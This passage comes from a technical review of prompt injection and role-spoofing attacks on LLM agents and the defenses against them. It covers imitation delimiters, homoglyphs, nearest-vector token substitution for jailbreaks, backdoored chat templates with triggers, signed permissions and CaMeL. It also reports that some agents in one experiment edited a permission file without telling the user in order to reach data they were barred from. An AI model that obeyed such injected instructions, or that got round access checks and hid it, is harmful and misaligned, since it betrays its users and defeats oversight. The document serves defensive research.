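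A copied delimiter that looks perfect to a person can work less well in an attack than one with obvious mistakes. Chang and colleagues also wrote the delimiters in homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like the usual letters but have different codes. The attack success rate dropped from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss-120b, the same rates as for plain injection. On Llama 4 it fell from 17.2% to 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for plain injection. The homoglyph versions also produced hidden states very different from those of the originals.

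Zhu and colleagues found copies that no person would recognize. When a filter deleted the special tokens in their jailbreak, they substituted the ordinary tokens with the nearest vectors, where the distance between vectors v₁ and v₂ is

d(v₁, v₂) = ‖v₁ − v₂‖.

They had first compared only the directions of the vectors, which confused some models because ordinary tokens usually have much longer vectors than special tokens. When they compared by distance instead, the best substitute for one end-of-message marker was a misspelled fragment of computer code.

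On four open-weight models, the jailbreak succeeded 62.0% of the time with the real special tokens and 26.4% when a filter deleted them. Replacing the special tokens with the most similar ordinary tokens restored most of the lost success. With randomly chosen replacements, the jailbreak succeeded 28.6% of the time, about the same as asking directly. On Microsoft's Phi-4, using slightly less similar substitutes lowered the success rate by 33.9 percentage points.

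Finding such substitutes requires the model's weights, and the attacker in this test was the user. Taken with the homoglyphs, though, the results suggest that a substitute works if the model represents it like the real delimiter, whether or not the two look alike to a person. A filter based on appearance will therefore miss some effective substitutes.

### Style or structure

Phantom's results suggest that an attack's success depends on tag-like structure, while the role-confusion study attributes success to style. Both can be true, partly because only one of the two could have made the attacks work in each experiment. Forged reasoning has no delimiters, so it could succeed only through its style. Phantom's attacks had already failed on wording alone, so they needed the template.

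As a rough sketch, suppose that a model adds up the evidence that a line in an email comes from the user:

E = s + d − g.

Here s is the evidence from the line's style, d is the evidence from any imitation delimiters, and g is the weight the model gives to the genuine label, which marks the line as tool output. The model obeys the line if E is positive. In the attacks that Deng and colleagues selected, s was smaller than g but s + d was larger, so removing the template was bound to stop them. In a successful attack that relies only on style, d is zero and s is larger than g. A single model could be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

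The role-confusion study contains evidence that structure matters. Of the 212 framings on gpt-oss-20b, the five that gave the command the highest user scores all put it inside tag-like user markers. Three imitated the formats of other models, one used the word "USER" in square brackets, and one was gpt-oss's own format with the role in capitals.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of evidence separately on newer models. They showed a model a conversation and asked whether a few words from it came from a tool result. In one version, a single message contained the text of several real messages from different speakers, without imitation delimiters. In the other, random web text replaced the messages to remove clues from style, and imitation delimiters surrounded some of the text.

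Which attack worked better differed from model to model. Misleading content almost never worked on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation delimiters often did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by imitation delimiters. Deng and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B, while Ye and colleagues worked mostly with gpt-oss-20b, so some of their disagreement may come from the models they chose.

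An attacker can use both kinds of evidence at once. Edelman and colleagues put user-like requests inside imitation user delimiters and planted them in tool results. Models refuse some of AgentDojo's harmful tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers compared how often the model followed the planted requests with how often it did the same tasks for the real user.

| Model | Did the task for the user | Did the task when injected |
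|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, a planted request was almost exactly as effective as a real one. In a second test with harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These attackers had an advantage over the supplier, because they could insert any characters into a tool result without the tool escaping them. A mail tool that escapes or removes brackets might stop some of these attacks.

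### What follows for the four designs

In terms of the sketch, hiding, randomizing, signing and reserving all help keep the genuine label correct, but none of them increases g, the weight the model gives that label.

Hiding the format is the least useful of the three measures against role confusion. Forged reasoning doesn't depend on the format, and inexact copies of delimiters often work, including on closed models. Hiding the model's reasoning doesn't help much either. Ye and colleagues used prompts that made models with hidden reasoning reveal some of it in their visible answers. They found that one shared set of examples was enough to imitate most models' reasoning.

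A random string in each delimiter would stop the supplier from writing an exact copy. But if a model accepts a template with a tenth of its characters changed, it may also accept one with the wrong string, unless the developer has trained it not to.

Signing has no effect on style, since the email's tag is valid whether or not a line in it sounds like the user.

Reserved tokens keep the real delimiters out of the email, but Phantom's attack on Qwen3-8B worked almost as well when the delimiters' characters were only ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues report, however, that Zhan and colleagues found imitations less effective than real special tokens on Qwen3, Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and another open model. The benefit of reserving the tokens seems to range from large to almost none, depending on the model and the attack.

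Removing all brackets from outside text stopped Phantom on Qwen3-8B, but it would damage web pages and computer code, which are full of brackets, and an attacker can look for another format. When Deng and colleagues added a filter that deleted XML-like tags, Phantom's success rate against GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo's Workspace tasks fell only from 76.0% to 74.0%. Forged reasoning would also pass through such a filter.

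Correct labels are still necessary, because even a model that followed its labels perfectly would obey real delimiters in an email.

### Can training make the labels prevail?

A developer could reply that role confusion results from how companies currently train models and that better training will remove it. The task itself is easy, because a model can tell who is speaking by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, could do this with only two layers.

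Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn that rule, because style and delimiters indicate different roles only in an attack. In normal conversations, the user's messages sound like a user and have user delimiters, so the model can almost always identify the role from style alone.

Edelman and colleagues studied how training affects this by training a two-layer toy model in three stages. It first learned mostly from conversations with no markers between messages, then from conversations with special tokens, and finally from attacks in which a tool message sounded like a user. After the second stage, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitation delimiters, but it mistook user-like content in a tool message for a user's message. The third stage fixed that weakness, but the model now relied on structure and failed to distinguish real delimiters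 from imitations. An attack that combined imitation delimiters with user-like content worked nearly as well as before.

They found a similar problem in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which imitation delimiters and misleading content both fooled completely at first. They trained one copy of the model on each kind of attack, and each copy did very well on new attacks of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained on imitation delimiters got no better at resisting misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content identified the speaker correctly at most 36.2% of the time against a few kinds of imitation delimiter, and did not improve at all against imitations of Qwen's own format.

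These results are partly encouraging, because the copy trained on imitation delimiters also learned to reject imitations of Qwen's own format, which its training had not included. Training on both kinds of attack at once is an obvious next step. Edelman and colleagues accept that such data might solve the problem entirely in future models, but they call adding more special cases brittle, because a model can learn the cases without learning the rule.

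OpenAI's training of GPT-5-Mini offers evidence on a larger scale. Guo and colleagues had a second language model write attacks during training and revise them against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini, so the attacks became harder to resist as the model improved. A short program checked whether each answer followed the higher-ranking instruction. Some exercises contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

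GPT-5-Mini resisted 94.1% of attacks on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it resisted 88.2%, up from 63.8%, a reduction in failures of about two thirds. Its performance on everyday tasks fell modestly, from a 71% win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model to 66%.

Guo and colleagues measured only behavior, so their results don't show whether the model now relies on labels or has become better at recognizing attacks. OpenAI could find out by applying role probes to the model before and after the training. If the model had come to rely more on labels, user-like text in a tool result would have a much lower user score than before.

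The difference matters because recognizing attacks has drawbacks. A model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning, but can't distinguish the two, will also distrust its real reasoning. Likewise, a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will be less useful to people who need to upload one. Ye and colleagues argue that this kind of defense undermines the purpose of having roles.

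Designs that add the role to every token's vector might help, because they give the label more chances to influence the model. But Edelman and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed on such designs, including ISE, tested forged delimiters.

Newer models are not always better at following role labels. In Edelman and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, planted requests succeeded about 63% as often as real ones against Claude Opus 4.8, but just as often as real ones against Claude Opus 5. Training can reduce particular kinds of role confusion, but as of December 2026 there is no published evidence of a model that follows its labels whatever the style and structure of the text.

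A provider always knows each message's true role, so it can also use the labels to detect role confusion while the model is running. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on conversations made of random tokens and raised an alarm when a model represented part of a tool result as coming from the user. These probes separated successful attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly and did better than probes trained on realistic attacks. Asking the model who wrote each passage was less reliable, because an attacker could tell the model what to answer.

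*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reported less encouraging results with its own version of Ye and colleagues' probes. In an exploratory test on newer Qwen and Gemma models, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This test measured how much text in a user message resembled a system message, so it doesn't directly test Edelman and colleagues' detector. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector can't catch an injection that the model obeys while correctly treating it as tool output.

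## Checks made by code outside the model

Developers can limit the damage when a model ignores its labels by having the program that carries out its tool calls verify a signature first. The program can refuse to act if the signature is invalid or doesn't cover the request, even if an email caused the model to make that request. This check provides the usual guarantee of cryptography, as does the one in Prompt Fencing's gateway. The scope of the guarantee depends on when the program checks the signature.

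### Before the model reads

*A2AS*, a framework whose contributors work at companies including AWS, Cisco and Google, checks prompts on their way to the model. Software computes a hash from each prompt's origin, content and metadata. If the hash doesn't match, the application can reject the prompt and log the whole request for investigators. The hash needs a secret key because anyone could recompute an ordinary hash after changing the text.

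In one of the framework's examples, an email assistant reviews a week's mail. One of the 1,337 messages contains an instruction to forward mail to an attacker. Its hash is valid, like the tag on the supplier's email, so it passes the check. The model detects the attack and leaves the message out of its report, but that depends on the model's judgment.

*A2AS* also includes behavior certificates, which list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. Code enforces them when the agent acts. The other three controls are text in the prompt: tags around outside content, security warnings, and rules for the application. In one example, a rule against sending email appears only in the prompt, so a deceived model could still try to send one. If the same rule were in a certificate, code would block the email.

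### Before a tool runs

Chan (2025), in *Encrypted Prompt*, proposes attaching permissions to every request:

1. The user's device decides what the user may do at that moment, based on facts such as whether they have entered a password in the last five minutes.
2. The device adds these permissions to the request, together with a public key for verifying them.
3. The server checks the key, and the model processes the request.
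4. The server compares each tool call with the permissions. If a call exceeds them, the server refuses it or asks the user for further verification.

The permissions can be a single level, a yes or no for each tool, or a graph of which calls may follow one another.

Chan's method of protecting the permissions looks too weak. The server looks up the private key for the stated permissions and checks that it matches the attached public key. Someone who has seen a request with broader permissions could copy both the permissions and the public key, and they would still match. A real signature should cover the permissions, the user, the session and an expiry time. If the user might be the attacker, the server should issue the permissions, because people can tamper with their own devices.

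Suppose the email assistant's developer makes these changes. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the server signs a permission that lets this user read mail in this session for the next ten minutes. The model then reads the supplier's email, mistakes the extra line for a request from the user, and calls the forwarding tool to send the whole inbox to an outside address.

The program that runs the tools verifies the signature and confirms that the permission is genuine and current. But the list of allowed actions doesn't include forwarding, so the program refuses the call. The inbox isn't forwarded, even though role confusion has completely deceived the model.

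When the model had to act on signed labels, the attacker's chance of success was at most ε + p, where p was the chance that the model obeys a correctly labeled injection. For an action outside the permissions, p no longer matters:

P(forbidden action) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the chance that the attacker forges a permission or bypasses the check. The bound holds even if the model follows every injected instruction.

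Much of this protection comes from the check itself. If the program looks up the permissions in its own database, a signature adds little. As with prompts, signing matters when someone could change the permissions on their way to the program.

### Permissions that can only shrink

Agents often write instructions for other agents, which raises the question of what permissions the new instructions should carry. Under *Protecting Context and Prompts*, each signed prompt has a policy with a set of allowed resources, A, and a set of denied ones, D. If an agent derives a new prompt whose own rules are A₂ and D₂, the software gives it

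A′ = A ∩ A₂ and D′ = D ∪ D₂.

It also keeps the stricter of any other limits, such as read-only access. The new prompt can therefore add restrictions but never remove them. A′ can contain only what was in A, so permissions can't grow however long the chain becomes. The paper states this as a theorem, along with three others about denials and the length of the chain.

In the email example, the deceived assistant might ask a second agent to forward the inbox. That agent normally has permission to read and forward mail, but the user's request allowed only reading. Only reading is in both sets of permissions, so the check at the mail tool blocks any forwarding.

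The theorems assume that the policy lists the right things. In one of the paper's examples, the policy denies anything matching "*credential*", and an agent tries to read a file called "cred.txt". The paper counts the attempt as blocked, but ordinary wildcard matching would miss the file because its name doesn't contain the word "credential". A short list of allowed files would be safer. The paper names policy writing as its biggest limitation.

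### Harm within the permissions

Chan concedes that permissions can't stop a harmful action that they allow, and *Protecting Context and Prompts* acknowledges the same limitation in its own design. An attacker can easily exploit this in the email example. If the user asks the assistant to confirm the new delivery date, the server has to grant permission to send mail, and the injected line could then get the assistant to send private messages to an outside address.

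A server rule that allows mail only to the supplier would not stop this attack, because the supplier wrote the injected line. A reply that confirms Thursday and quotes the user's bank statements would pass the check. The developer could restrict the reply to a fixed sentence or require the user to approve it, but either would make the assistant less convenient.

Even a read-only assistant can do harm. If the email causes it to report that the supplier has a new bank account, the user may send money there. The program won't block this, because the assistant hasn't called a forbidden tool.

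### How well permission checks work

*A2AS* and *Encrypted Prompt* argue for their designs without experiments. *Protecting Context and Prompts* reports detecting every attack in six categories with no false alarms, but it describes only one representative attack for each category and doesn't give the number of trials. The main defense against one category, attacks that reword a forbidden request, is a model's score of how far the agent has drifted from the original request. The paper classifies that score as advisory.

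*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a policy gate that examines each action an agent proposes. If the gate approves the action, it issues a credential that works only once and only for the exact bytes that will run. An attacker therefore can't reuse an old approval, or get a harmless command approved and then substitute another.

On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's commands ran directly and 7.7% of the time with Jing's architecture, which also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. The credential guarantees that the approved command is the one that runs, but whether the gate approves the right commands depends on its rules.

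*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a permission system that restricts tool calls using a policy derived from the user's request. The attacker used a language model to improve each injection over six rounds, knowing only how often the attack had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense and 7.7% with Progent.

Progent lowered models' completion rates on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. Permissions are evidently much harder to write when the request doesn't specify what the agent will need to do.

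### At the data store

The server that holds the data can also make the check. Many companies store several customers' records in one database and give each tool a parameter that names the customer. The server then verifies that the user may see that customer's records. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stochastic Deputy* that if a user manages three hotels and is working on one, a deceived agent can name either of the others and still pass the check.

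One design removes the parameter that specifies the hotel, so the agent cannot request one outside the user's rights. The server instead reads the permitted hotels from an identity token signed by the company's login service and restricts every database query to those hotels.

Baig and colleagues compared tools with and without the parameter as part of an experiment with 373 trials and eight model configurations. In some trials, the user asked for a plausible-sounding comparison with another hotel. When the tool had the parameter, agents tried to get the other hotel's records in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool supplied them every time. A rule in the prompt against looking at other hotels prevented this in all 33 trials that used it, but such a rule works only if models follow it.

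Without the parameter, the tool never supplied another hotel's records in 56 trials, but agents still got them in 12 of those trials. The test kept the permitted hotel's name in an ordinary file, and these agents used a command line to edit the file or write a new one without telling the user.

An agent that can rewrite a file still can't sign a new token without the login service's private key. Baig and colleagues tested this kind of check on their company's live system, where the server rejected every token with widened permissions, a corrupted signature or no signature. This is unusually direct evidence for signing, although they did not create a valid token to confirm that the server would accept it.

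Some agents in the experiment borrowed another trial's file instead of changing their own. A signature alone would not prevent this, because a borrowed token is genuine. The application also has to keep tokens where the agent can't read them. A token may also grant more access than the task needs. The manager's token lists all three hotels, so a deceived agent could still reach the other two unless the login service issued a token for only the hotel involved in the task.

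### A tampered chat template

All these designs assume that the application uses the chat template its developer wrote. For open-weight models, the template is a small program that users download with the tokenizer, and anyone who alters it can add text to every conversation. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in the system message this way, telling the model to give a particular answer whenever the input contained a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf".

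The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the user never sees the instruction. Hiding, randomizing or reserving the role delimiters would not help, because the template puts the instruction inside genuine system delimiters.

The researchers tested the attack on Llama-3.1-70B by having it classify sentences as positive or negative. When the trigger was present, the model gave the attacker's answer 99.6% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed above 94%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The attack was weaker when the model sorted product reviews into six categories, succeeding 35.6% of the time against a baseline of 16.7%.

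Wang and colleagues also report success rates above 90% on three models they class as closed, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They couldn't change those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system message instead. The results show that the models follow such an instruction, but not that an outsider could insert one into a provider's template.

Hugging Face's scanners missed the tampered files used in the attack. GPT-4o checked 40 tampered templates five times each and flagged them in only 7.5% of those checks.

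The developer can address this threat by signing the template, tokenizer and weights together. The program that loads the model then refuses to start if any byte has changed. The template can be public. Wang and colleagues recommend checking templates for malicious instructions and did not test signatures, but a signature would reliably reveal tampering as long as the user has the developer's genuine public key.

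People often download copies of a model that someone else has compressed or trained further. Each modified copy needs a new signature, which shows who published it but not whether its template is harmless.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits an agent's actions by fixing its plan before it reads any untrusted text. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For the email assistant, the program might be:

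```
email = get_latest_email()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this email", email)
show_to_user(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. The supplier's email goes to the quarantined model and never to the planner. The extra line may spoil the summary, but it can't cause the inbox to be forwarded, because the program has no step for forwarding.

Even if the supplier knew both models' chat templates, forged every delimiter and took complete control of the quarantined model, the program would still have only those three steps. CaMeL therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, because this protection doesn't depend on a secret format. It doesn't need a key either if the interpreter and its records remain under trusted control.

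*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow paths in a program determined by trusted information. CaMeL's interpreter also records where each value came from, so it can enforce policies on the data in a tool call. For example, it could refuse to send private data to someone who has no right to read it, which would close part of the gap that permissions leave.

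Untrusted text can still affect which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program pays an invoice when the email describes it as approved, the supplier can trigger the payment by writing in the email that the invoice is approved. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity.

Information can also leak through such choices. Suppose a program sends an outsider "yes" if the user's calendar contains a certain name and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the trusted program, so a system that only tracks copied data would treat them as safe, although the answer reveals whether the name is in the calendar. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that one agent of this type is secure whatever its quarantined model does, and that labels that track data but not choices are insufficient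 for some plans. CaMeL's interpreter misses some of the dependencies that choices create.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but pasted the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated it as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

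Their solution gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and never with the separate channels. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks on single agents never succeeded against CaMeL in the banking and Slack tasks, and succeeded in fewer than 6% of the travel cases on every model.

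### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses that Ma and colleagues tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of the tasks without a defense and 40.4% with CaMeL. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 63.2% to 28.1%.

These defenses seem to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave groups of agents 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

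Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If a tool's result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can only follow the program it already has. *Twin Agent* (2026) identifies the same weakness in plan-first designs generally.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, so the planner can't know the steps in advance. Such requests are also the most dangerous. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and 43.3% when the request specified everything. An agent that has to do whatever a page lists has no general way to tell the owner's entries from an attacker's.

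*Trident* (2026) tries to recover some flexibility by using three models. The planner proposes tool calls and can ask questions about untrusted data. A second model reads the data and answers in a format the software fixed in advance. The third writes the security policy from the user's task and the tool descriptions, without seeing the planner's proposals or any tool results, so an email returned by a tool can't influence the policy. If the format allows only yes or no, whoever supplied the data can't use the answer to pass the planner a command, but may still influence which step the planner proposes next.
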